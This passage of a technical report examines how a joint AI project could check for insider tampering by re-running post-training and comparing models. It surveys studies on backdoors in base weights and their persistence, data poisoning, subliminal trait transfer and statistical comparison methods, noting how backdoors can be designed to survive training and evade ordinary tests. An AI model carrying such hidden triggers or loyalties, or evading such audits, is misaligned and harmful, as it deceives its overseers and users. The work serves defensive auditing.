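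Cryptography might eventually allow some of this without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to a dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data and get the answer with a proof that it is correct. The survey describes proofs of training as much harder than proofs about a model's use, and the research is still at the prototype stage, so a joint project shouldn't count on proofs of training for a large model.

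Before either side sees any results, the partners should record which inputs the runs share, how many re-runs there will be, how the second party will choose its final checkpoint, which behaviors they will compare, and how large a difference will require an explanation. Without this record, a state that wants to make an accusation can search thousands of comparisons for a striking difference, and a state that wants to avoid a dispute can dismiss any difference that appears. *Identically Trained Language Models* fixed each prediction and the rule for reading its result before running the experiment.

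The plan can describe the tests without revealing all the prompts. If the official team knew every prompt, an insider could train the model to behave well on exactly those. Cursor draws its internal benchmark from its engineers' own coding sessions for a related reason, to keep the tasks out of training data. The second party should write its secret prompts in advance and give the other partners a hash of the list. When it reveals the prompts, everyone can verify that it did not choose them after seeing the models. It should also exclude prompts that appear in either side's training data, because a model may respond unusually to a prompt it has trained on.

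Using the project's own cluster for the second run is convenient, but an insider who tampered with the official run may be able to access the second one too. If the second party uses its own machines, the project has to send the base weights and perhaps all of its data to a national facility, where they could leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a mutually trusted data center for re-running parts of a declared training run, and the same facility could host a complete second run. It would have to be large enough for reinforcement learning, and the partners would have to agree on who controls its software.

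The engineers who do the second run should not have worked on the official one. They will still need help, since even a well-documented recipe leaves out things that its developers know from experience. The partners can let them ask the official team questions but keep a written record of the answers, so that this advice also becomes part of the inventory.

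## Tampering that the second run would inherit

Tampering with any input that the two runs share can affect both models. Suppose an insider has hidden a backdoor in the base weights and it survives both runs, so that each finished model misbehaves on 20% of the prompts that contain the trigger. Even if the test includes such prompts, it shows no difference between the models. Adding prompts or re-runs would only confirm more precisely that the difference is zero, and the second party might end up trusting the official model more than it did before the check.

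Agreement between the runs is therefore evidence only about the inputs that the second party replaced. The table compares the three kinds of re-run for tampering in five places. It assumes that each re-run shares exactly the inputs listed for it in the previous section, and that some test prompt brings out the altered behavior. A malicious reward in reinforcement learning counts as tampering with the reward model or the training code, depending on where the insider put it.

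| Where the tampering is | Same-data re-run | Same-specification re-run | Own-specification re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | In both models if it survives post-training; comparison probably misses it | In both models if it survives; comparison probably misses it | In both models if it survives; comparison probably misses it |
| Post-training data | In both models; comparison misses it | In official model only; comparison could show it | In official model only; hard to tell from intended differences |
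| Preference labels or reward model | In both models; comparison misses it | In official model only; comparison could show it | In official model only; hard to tell from intended differences |
| Training code | In both models; comparison misses it | In official model only; comparison could show it | In official model only; hard to tell from intended differences |
| Final weights, swapped after training | In official model only; comparison shows it most clearly here | In official model only; comparison could show it | In official model only; hard to tell from intended differences |

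Poisoned data might occasionally affect one model and not the other, even when both runs use the same data. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the position of the poisoned examples in the training order affected whether the model learned the planted behavior. A new seed changes the order, so a weak poisoning could succeed in the official run and fail in the second. But two random shuffles differ much less than the orders in that experiment, so a re-run can't be relied on to produce such a difference.

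Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoning spread over several stages can succeed where poisoning in a single stage would not. If the second party replaces only one stage's data, its model may therefore be clean, and the comparison may expose the tampering. Investigators should still examine the other stages, since the replaced data may have held only part of the poison.

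### Hidden behavior in the base weights

No re-run replaces the base weights, so everything in the table's first row depends on how well hidden behavior survives post-training. In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), models inserted vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as showing that some hidden behaviors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

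In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object that Hubinger's team installed the behavior after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. They doubt that a real attacker would have access at that point. This objection is weaker for a joint project, where an insider who handles the base weights might have that access.

Zhang and colleagues instead planted four behaviors in the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Three of the behaviors persisted: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating private text from the prompt after a trigger, and favoring a particular product or false claim whenever the topic came up. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not persist. One plausible reason is that safety training directly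 targets harmful compliance but not, for example, product preferences.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports results that fit this explanation. The researchers used a switch into German as a stand-in for a malicious hidden behavior, and trained against it with German questions answered in English. The behavior almost vanished in Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to under 30% of triggered prompts but did not remove it. But a second party, unlike these researchers, does not know which behavior to train against. Its safety data will probably cover dangerous requests in general and include nothing about loyalty to one official.

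Training that isn't aimed at the hidden behavior has had uneven effects. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor stage by stage in three coding models. At first the harmful behavior appeared on every triggered prompt. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, it appeared on 8% of them in the 3-billion-weight model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In another version of the test, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from 100 prompts with one reply each, so the rise could easily be chance.

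The same experiment included a backdoor that the researchers had designed to withstand later training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it still worked on 74% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. An insider who expects the second party to repeat post-training has good reason to design a backdoor this way. The results for the largest model call for more caution, because its success rate on a set of software tasks fell from 33.7% before the researchers inserted any backdoor to about 6% afterwards. An ordinary performance test would have exposed that tampering.

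Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the second party's situation in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. The hidden behavior was to run a harmful command on the user's machine when a trigger was present. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, following a sequence modeled on the Olmo 3 recipe. With one trigger, the 4-billion model ran the command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimization and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With another trigger, the figure after reinforcement learning was 10.5%.

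These percentages are the share of prompts on which the behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts. A model that misbehaved in 8% of its attempts on every prompt would score about 93%, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. Auditors who sample each prompt only once or twice would see the behavior on a much smaller share of prompts.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of shell tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the test prompts. Testing the base model before post-training wouldn't have helped much either. The behavior was rare at that point because the model had not yet learned the chat format, and it emerged once supervised fine-tuning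 taught the model that format. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed more generally, in *Watch Your Steps*, that harmful behavior can lie dormant in a base model and emerge only after someone else fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

It is unclear how these findings carry over to frontier models. Hu and colleagues found that persistence rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, though their models came from two different families. Even the largest model in either study is small by current standards. A state that fears tampering in the base model should assume that a competent insider's backdoor will survive post-training, and should look for it by means other than a second run.

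Comparing the two runs can sometimes reveal a backdoor in the shared base weights, because the runs may weaken it by different amounts. If the backdoor still works on 20% of triggered prompts after the official run but on only 5% after a longer second run, tests that include the trigger will show a gap of 15 percentage points. That gap could mislead investigators, who might search the official post-training data for a fault that was already in the base model.

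A second party could try to remove tampering from its copy of the base, so that the two post-trained models would differ more. Huang and colleagues tested one method on an 8-billion-parameter model that contained an unknown backdoor. They trained in a harmless backdoor of their own, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one would disappear too. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In 35 of 40 runs that included the second step, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. But all of these backdoors had been added through fine-tuning, and the method may be less effective against one learned during pretraining. It would also add another difference between the two models that tampering didn't cause.

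### Subliminal learning

A second party can write entirely new training data and still import a hidden trait if one of the project's models helps write the data. The cause is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats. The student now names the cat more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

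Reading the data would not reveal the problem, because the trait only shifts the statistics of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's. The random sequences preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. The rest presumably depends on the order of the numbers or on their relation to the prompt.

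Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, let θ be the shared starting weights and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ + d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs on the unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

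d · s = η‖Jd‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the teacher acquired its love of cats through a small training step, d points in a direction that strengthens that preference, so the student's movement will tend to strengthen it too. The argument holds only for small changes. It also fails if the student has a different base, because the gap between the two models' outputs then comes mostly from their separate pretraining, and a given weight need not do the same job in both networks.

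Fine-tuning the second model on the output of the project's specialists would save a great deal of reinforcement learning. But because the specialists and the second model descend from the same base, it would also create the conditions that the argument describes.

Later work disputes how far the effect extends. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The transfer was strongest for LoRA matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When a Qwen model had its default system prompt in both training and testing, its preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the researchers trained it with that prompt but tested it with no system prompt,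 the rate reached only about 13%. If the result for training all the weights held in general, a second party that trained this way, as developers commonly do for large models, would have little risk of inheriting tampering through this effect.

Results that Tang and colleagues published in October 2026 contradict the strong form of that claim. They found transfer even when they trained all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. They also found it between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size and architecture, so transfer does not require a shared base. A shared base still makes a large difference when the student trains on text the teacher wrote. Among Pythia pairs from the same base, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase in these cases was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights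 and the order of the pretraining data both differed, only 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of 0.8 points.

The advantage of a shared base was much less consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. In this setting, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a teacher from a different base had a stronger effect than one from the student's own base. DeepSeek used this kind of training to combine its specialists in V4, so a second party might well want to use it too. If it does, choosing a teacher from a different base may offer little protection.

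Both studies can be right about the models they tested. Nief and colleagues mostly used post-trained models with 4 and 7 billion weights, while Tang and colleagues did most of their detailed work on a far smaller base model. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also came after long fine-tuning that damaged the students' language ability. Nobody has shown that a secret loyalty passes through number sequences into a frontier model. But real post-training data cover a wide range of topics, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite evidence that broad prompts make transfer between unrelated models more likely than number sequences do.

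Testing the student only for the feared trait may miss other traits it picked up from the teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, among other things, and measured which preferences grew in the students. In 678 of 900 cases, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher given a preference for emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. All of their teachers and students shared a starting checkpoint, as the project's specialists and the second model would. An auditor who checked only for loyalty to one named politician might similarly miss a weaker sympathy for that politician's party, although no experiment has tested this.

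### Choosing teachers and graders

Given these findings, no model that the project's insiders could have altered should write, score or select training material for the second run. Removing suspicious examples from the teacher's output is not enough, because subliminal learning can occur even after researchers have removed every explicit reference to the trait. A trial in which nothing seems to pass to the student is not enough either, because Hu, Koyejo and Potts found that data with no apparent effect under one training method could transmit the trait under another.

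The rule excludes the official model, its earlier checkpoints, the project's specialists, and any reward model the project has trained, but it allows specialists that the second party trains from the shared base with its own data. Any tampering these specialists inherit from the base is already in the second model, so using them as teachers adds no new source of tampering, though training them is expensive.

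Models from developers outside the project are a cheaper source of replies. But if the same outside model writes replies for both runs, it could pass a hidden trait to both, and agreement between them would again be weak evidence against tampering. The second party should therefore prefer outside models that the official run did not use, ideally several from unrelated developers. Using human writers avoids subliminal learning altogether, provided that they don't secretly use a model to write their replies.

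Graders need the same care, even though the student isn't trained on text they wrote. Hu, Koyejo and Potts describe work in which a biased model passed its trait to a student just by choosing which existing preference pairs to use. A reward model or model judge has similar influence over the second run, because its scores determine which of the student's replies training makes more likely. None of these experiments tested a judge in reinforcement learning, but the second party has little to lose by assuming the danger is the same. This is another reason for the second party to use its own rule-based checkers wherever it can.

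Strictly, the rule also forbids reusing problems that an official model helped to filter by difficulty, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. Reusing them is probably a small risk, because a model has much less opportunity to pass on a hidden preference when sorting mathematics problems by difficulty than when choosing between two replies about politics. If the second party reuses them, the partners should record the filtering model among the shared inputs that the comparison cannot check.

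## Why two untampered runs should agree, and where they need not

A difference between the two models is suspicious only if there is reason to expect untampered runs to agree. In much of preference training, the objective has exactly one best model, so two parties with the same objective and starting point are aiming at the same result. How close they get depends on how well real training follows the objective and how much of the model's behavior the objective covers.

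### The single best model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a training prompt, y is a reply written by the model π, and r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives that reply. E denotes the average over prompts and replies. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, normally from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over π's own replies, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives reply y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a small β lets π move further from π_ref to increase reward.

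Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on earlier work to derive the model that maximizes this objective. For a single prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

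β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change the first term, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. The KL divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best model.

Under this formula, the best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization from the same formula, so the argument covers that method too. The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, which a real network can do only approximately.

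### What separates two such models

Suppose that the official run and the second run each reach their best model with the same β. Dividing one formula by the other and taking logarithms gives

log(π₁*/π₂*) = log(π_ref,1/π_ref,2) + (r₁ − r₂)/β + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt. It cancels when one compares two replies, as does any bonus that a reward model gives to all replies to the same prompt. Two untampered models can therefore differ for only two reasons: their reference models differ, or their rewards rank or space the replies differently.

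In a same-data re-run, r₁ − r₂ is zero and only the reference models can differ. In a same-specification re-run, both terms contribute. An own-specification re-run has a different reward by design, so the formula gives no reason to expect agreement. A backdoor that both reference models inherit from the base weights cancels out of the formula.

Dividing by β can turn a small disagreement about reward into a large difference in behavior. Suppose the reward gap between two replies is 0.1 larger under one reward model than under the other. At β = 0.05, the log-odds between the replies shift by 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the odds change by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. The table repeats the calculation for all four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in an experiment on film reviews. The last column assumes that these are the only two possible replies.

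| β | Shift in log-odds | Change in odds | A reply given 50% of the time moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | × 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1 | × 2.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 0.02 | × 1.02 | 50.5% |

A reward difference of 0.1 reflects only a small difference in raters' preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models commonly use, converts a difference in reward into the share of raters who would prefer the higher-reward reply, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 52.5%. If the project's raters were evenly split between two replies and the second party's raters favored one by 52.5% to 47.5%, the best models at β = 0.05 would differ by that factor of 7.4.

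### Why real runs miss the optimum

No party has enough labels to determine the reward that precisely. If 400 raters compared the same two replies, the standard error on the result would be about 2.5 percentage points, as large as the disagreement in the example. Learning from many similar comparisons helps a reward model, but its scores still depend on chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently from the same starting model on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. They scored identical replies differently, and the differences were not just a constant shift, which would have been harmless.

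Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied what such differences do during training. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their seeds, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. On new examples of the kind used in training, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when the researchers used one reward model to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its summaries, and they disagreed most when the KL penalty was weak.

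Sharing a base model helps two runs agree, since reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely. But some of that agreement is on mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every reward model in a group rewarded certain faults, such as needlessly long summaries. Two untampered runs can learn the same fault, so agreement between them doesn't show that the behavior is good.

The reference models also differ, because each party does its own supervised fine-tuning. In principle, that stage also has a single optimum, the model that produces each reply to a prompt as often as it appears in the data. But most prompts appear with just one reply, so reaching the optimum would mean memorizing the dataset, and developers stop long before that. What the model has learned by then depends on the order of the examples and the learning rate. Small differences in the base model can matter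 too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work in which base models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining tokens refused different requests after identical post-training.

Preference training and reinforcement learning also end before they reach their optimum. *Olmo 3* reports that running reinforcement learning for longer produced a better model. The result also depends on the algorithm. In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared direct preference optimization with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that optimizes the same objective. Direct preference optimization achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Two parties that agree on the objective but use different algorithms, or stop at different points, should not expect to get the same model.

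Some reinforcement learning recipes leave out the KL penalty, and then the objective may no longer have a single best model. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, every correct solution earns the same reward, so any mix of correct solutions is equally good. One model might solve an equation by algebra and another by trying values, and both would be optimal. Even a slight KL penalty leaves only one optimal mix, because replies with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Without the penalty, the mix a model ends up with may depend on which solutions it happened to sample early, since training makes those more likely.

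Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that a small change in reward can abruptly change the best model's behavior when several replies tie for the highest reward. If ten replies tie and the model divides its probability equally among them, an arbitrarily small bonus for one reply moves the other 90% of the probability to it. A slightly different length penalty could therefore give two untampered models very different styles.

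Xu also proves that entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the model's choices random, prevents such jumps. The same bound holds for the KL penalty when the runs share a reference model. If one treats a whole reply as a single choice, no behavior's probability can differ between the two best models by more than the largest reward difference divided by 2β. With reward differences of at most 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points at β = 1. At β = 0.05 it is 100 points, so it doesn't restrict the difference.

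These theorems concern exact optima and may overstate the danger. Two runs that start from the same weights and take small steps often cannot jump to distant solutions, even without a KL penalty. The shared starting point then partly replaces the penalty, though nothing guarantees how much.

### Underspecification

All of these causes can make models differ on the prompts they trained on. The objective constrains behavior on other prompts much less, because it averages only over the training prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that π* is the best model for prompts in the training distribution, and they leave behavior outside it as an open question. A real model's behavior there depends on how the network generalizes.

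In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

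One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic from its early weeks, when case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose that infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. Transmission and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the data, but so do rates of 1.0 and 0.8. In the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of rates, and about 2% with the second. More early case counts would not help to choose between them.

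The closest parallel to a repeated post-training is an experiment in which D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 image classifiers from one shared checkpoint, varying only the seed and how they initialized the newly added weights. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Severely distorting the contrast raised the standard deviation to 1.9 points. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 9.4% of ordinary images of certain objects, but on 25.3% of images showing the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase is to be expected because the classifiers made many more errors on the unusual images and so had more ways to disagree.

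They found the same pattern in ten models that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random initialization used for fine-tuning. They behaved similarly on photographs from the four camera types in the training data, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a fifth type absent from that data.

An experiment with the language model BERT is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect a hidden bias. D'Amour and colleagues took five separately pretrained copies of BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The resulting models were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those jobs ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from differences between the pretraining runs, which two parties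 in a joint project would avoid by starting from the same base model. Even so, a state that found such a gap between two models could easily mistake it for deliberate tampering.

These systems are small and old, and today's assistants train on far more varied data, so fewer inputs are truly unfamiliar to them. Still, preference training shows a hint of the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, one with direct preference optimization (DPO) and one with PPO. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 10. This comparison is between two algorithms, so it can't show how much two runs of one recipe would differ.

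### Where to expect differences

The formula and the experiments together suggest that untampered models should agree most on common requests where one kind of reply earns a much higher reward than any other. A shift of 2 in the log-odds, which raised a reply's probability from 50% to 88% in the example, lowers a refusal rate of 99.9% only to 99.3%. Consistent with this, *Identically Trained Language Models* found that models generally refused the plainest harmful requests and complied with the strongest jailbreaks, whatever their ancestry. The non-refusal rates of models that shared a base were also closely correlated across prompts, at 0.984.

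Two untampered runs should differ more on borderline requests and on choices the reward barely affects, such as layout or which of two valid methods to use. They should differ most on inputs unlike anything in post-training, such as a rare language, a garbled document or an odd combination of instructions.

An insider has good reason to choose a trigger that users and testers rarely type, because one that occurred in ordinary conversation would soon reveal the backdoor. D'Amour and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their results suggest that untampered models differ most on the same kinds of inputs that are most likely to expose one. A gap between two runs on a strange prompt is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than an equal gap on a common one. To judge it, the second party needs to know how much untampered models differ on prompts that are just as strange.

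Searching for bad behavior makes the comparison harder. For a simple type of neural network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small, deliberately chosen change to the inputs can roughly triple one model's error while hardly affecting another that is equally accurate on ordinary data, even though nobody has tampered with either. If the same is true of language models, an auditor who keeps adjusting a prompt until the official model misbehaves will often find that the second model does not misbehave on it, and this alone would be little evidence of tampering.

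A working backdoor should still differ from chance variation in some respects. To raise the rate of sabotaged code from 0.1% to 90%, an insider has to shift the log-odds by about 9, far more than in the example above. Errors in the reward might cause a shift that large on an occasional prompt, especially when β is small, but they are much less likely to produce the same sabotage on hundreds of unrelated prompts that share only one phrase. A subtle loyalty would be harder to distinguish from chance, particularly if it appeared only as a slight lean on contested questions, where honest raters disagree and untampered models may well lean differently too.

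## Measuring the difference between two post-trained models

The second party can compare the two models by their replies, by the probabilities they give to each token, by their weights, or by the numbers they compute internally while reading a prompt. The later measures in the table require more access to the official model, which the project may be reluctant to grant.

| Measure | Access needed |
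|---|---|
| Average scores, response profiles, tests on samples of replies | Ability to send prompts and read replies |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Weight changes | The official weights and the base weights |
| Activations | The official weights and software to run them |

### Average scores and response profiles

The simplest comparison is to run both models on the same benchmarks and subtract their average scores. This can show that one model is generally weaker or refuses far more often, but it misses differences that cancel out across prompts.

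*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a case in which average refusal rates were misleading both when they matched and when they differed. To check that they could reproduce the Allen Institute's post-training of OLMo 2 1B, the researchers started from the base weights named on the model's public page and compared refusal rates on seven sets of prompts. All seven rates were within 3 percentage points of those of the institute's model, but the institute had started from a different base checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the post-training from the correct checkpoint, the refusal rate on one set was 5.2 points off, even though the two models were now much more alike. Two of the researchers' own runs, which differed only in their seeds, were 5.6 points apart on that set.

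Comparing response profiles revealed that one model had been built on the wrong base. A response profile gives the rate of some behavior on each prompt, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely two profiles rise and fall together. The model built on the wrong base correlated with the institute's at only 0.811, while two of the researchers' own runs correlated with each other at 0.933. With the right base, the correlation with the institute's model rose to 0.949.

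Profile correlation is therefore a good way to confirm that both runs started from the agreed base. The researchers also matched each model from the second post-training of their 75 bases to the most similar profile from the first. They found the right base all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used 50 randomly chosen prompts instead of about 3,200. But all these models had the same post-training recipe, so the matching might work less well for a same-specification re-run.

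Correlation is a poor way to find a narrow backdoor. Suppose two models have identical profiles on 3,000 prompts, with an average rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points. An insider then raises one model's rate from 0 to 100% on ten prompts. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.98, which is roughly what the study found when only the seed changed. Correlation also ignores any change that raises the rate by the same amount on every prompt. The second party should therefore report the correlation, the difference in average rates, and the prompts with the largest gaps.

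Much of the correlation between any two models comes from prompts that are easy or hard for all models. *Identically Trained Language Models* removed part of this effect using 1,212 prompts, each placing one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, the researchers estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, subtracted both, and correlated what remained across models. Before the subtraction, the correlation between models from the same base was 0.210 higher than the correlation between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Afterward, it was 0.525 higher.

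A second party could build its own prompts in the same way, for example by combining 40 politicians with 50 kinds of user. If a loyalty appears only when one particular politician is paired with one particular kind of user, most of its effect would remain after the subtraction.

### Correcting for sampling noise

A response profile is an estimate, because auditors sample a limited number of replies to each prompt. With 20 replies and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. This noise makes two models look less similar than they are, and even two separately sampled profiles of the same model would have a correlation below 1.

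The usual correction is more than a century old. Noise in one model's rates is independent of noise in the other's, so on average it leaves their covariance unchanged, but it does inflate both variances. Let ρ be a profile's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between prompts. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by √(ρₐ·ρ_b), and dividing by that factor recovers the true correlation:

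r_corrected = r / √(ρₐ·ρ_b).

If r is 0.93 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.979, so most of the apparent disagreement in this example was noise.

One can estimate ρ by splitting each prompt's 20 replies into two sets of ten, computing a profile from each set, and correlating the two profiles. This correlation, h, is the reliability of ten replies. The Spearman-Brown formula, ρ = 2h/(1 + h), converts it into the reliability of all 20. For instance, h = 0.905 gives ρ = 0.95. The corrected figure can slightly exceed 1 because the reliabilities are estimates. *Identically Trained Language Models* reports corrected values from 0.997 to 1.004 for twelve pairs of models that shared a base, data and seed and differed only in how the software divided the training among the chips.

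The correction does not remove errors by the judge, the model that labels each reply. If two models write nearly the same reply and the judge mislabels both, the error makes the models look more alike. The study tested for this with its 1,200 hand-labeled replies. The judge had labeled 212 refusals as compliance and 10 compliant replies as refusals. Models from the same base correlated at 0.773 under the judge's labels and 0.635 under the human ones. Both figures are low partly because they are based on three replies per prompt and are not corrected for noise. A second party that relies on an automated judge should have people label a sample of replies from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one.

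### Comparing samples of replies

A response profile covers only a behavior that someone has decided to count. A two-sample test checks more broadly whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. One common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a function k(u, v) that scores how similar two replies are, and it is defined by

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

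Here a and a′ are separate replies from the official model, b and b′ are separate replies from the second model, and E denotes an average. The result is zero if the two models have the same distribution of replies, and positive if replies from the same model tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's.

For example, let k be 1 when both replies are refusals or both comply, and 0 otherwise. If the official model refuses a prompt 50% of the time and the second model refuses it 70% of the time, the three averages are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.50, so MMD² is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. To test whether chance could produce such a value, one shuffles the labels showing which model wrote each reply, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

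The choice of k determines what the test can detect. The version above can't distinguish sound code from sabotaged code, because both count as compliance. A k based on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, would detect changes in topic and tone but could easily miss one altered line in a long program. For code, comparing the programs' security test results would be better.

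A small p-value is also weak evidence of tampering, because two untampered runs do not have exactly the same distribution. With enough replies, the test will detect even a slight difference in politeness. MMD is more useful as a distance, which the second party can compare with the distances among untampered runs.

### Token probabilities

Sampling replies is an inefficient way to find rare behavior. If a model sabotages one reply in 1,000, a sample of 20 replies will include a sabotaged one only about 2% of the time. With access to token probabilities, the second party can give both models the same prompt and partial reply, then compare their probabilities for the next token. For a fixed text, this comparison has no sampling noise.

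The KL divergence at each position, the usual summary of the difference, gives little weight to rare tokens because it multiplies the log of each token's probability ratio by the token's probability under the official model. Suppose the official model gives the first token of a harmful command a probability of 0.001, and the second model gives it 0.00001. The official model is 100 times more likely to produce this token, yet the token adds only 0.001 × log 100 ≈ 0.005 nats to the divergence. The ratio of the two probabilities is a better measure for tokens that matter.

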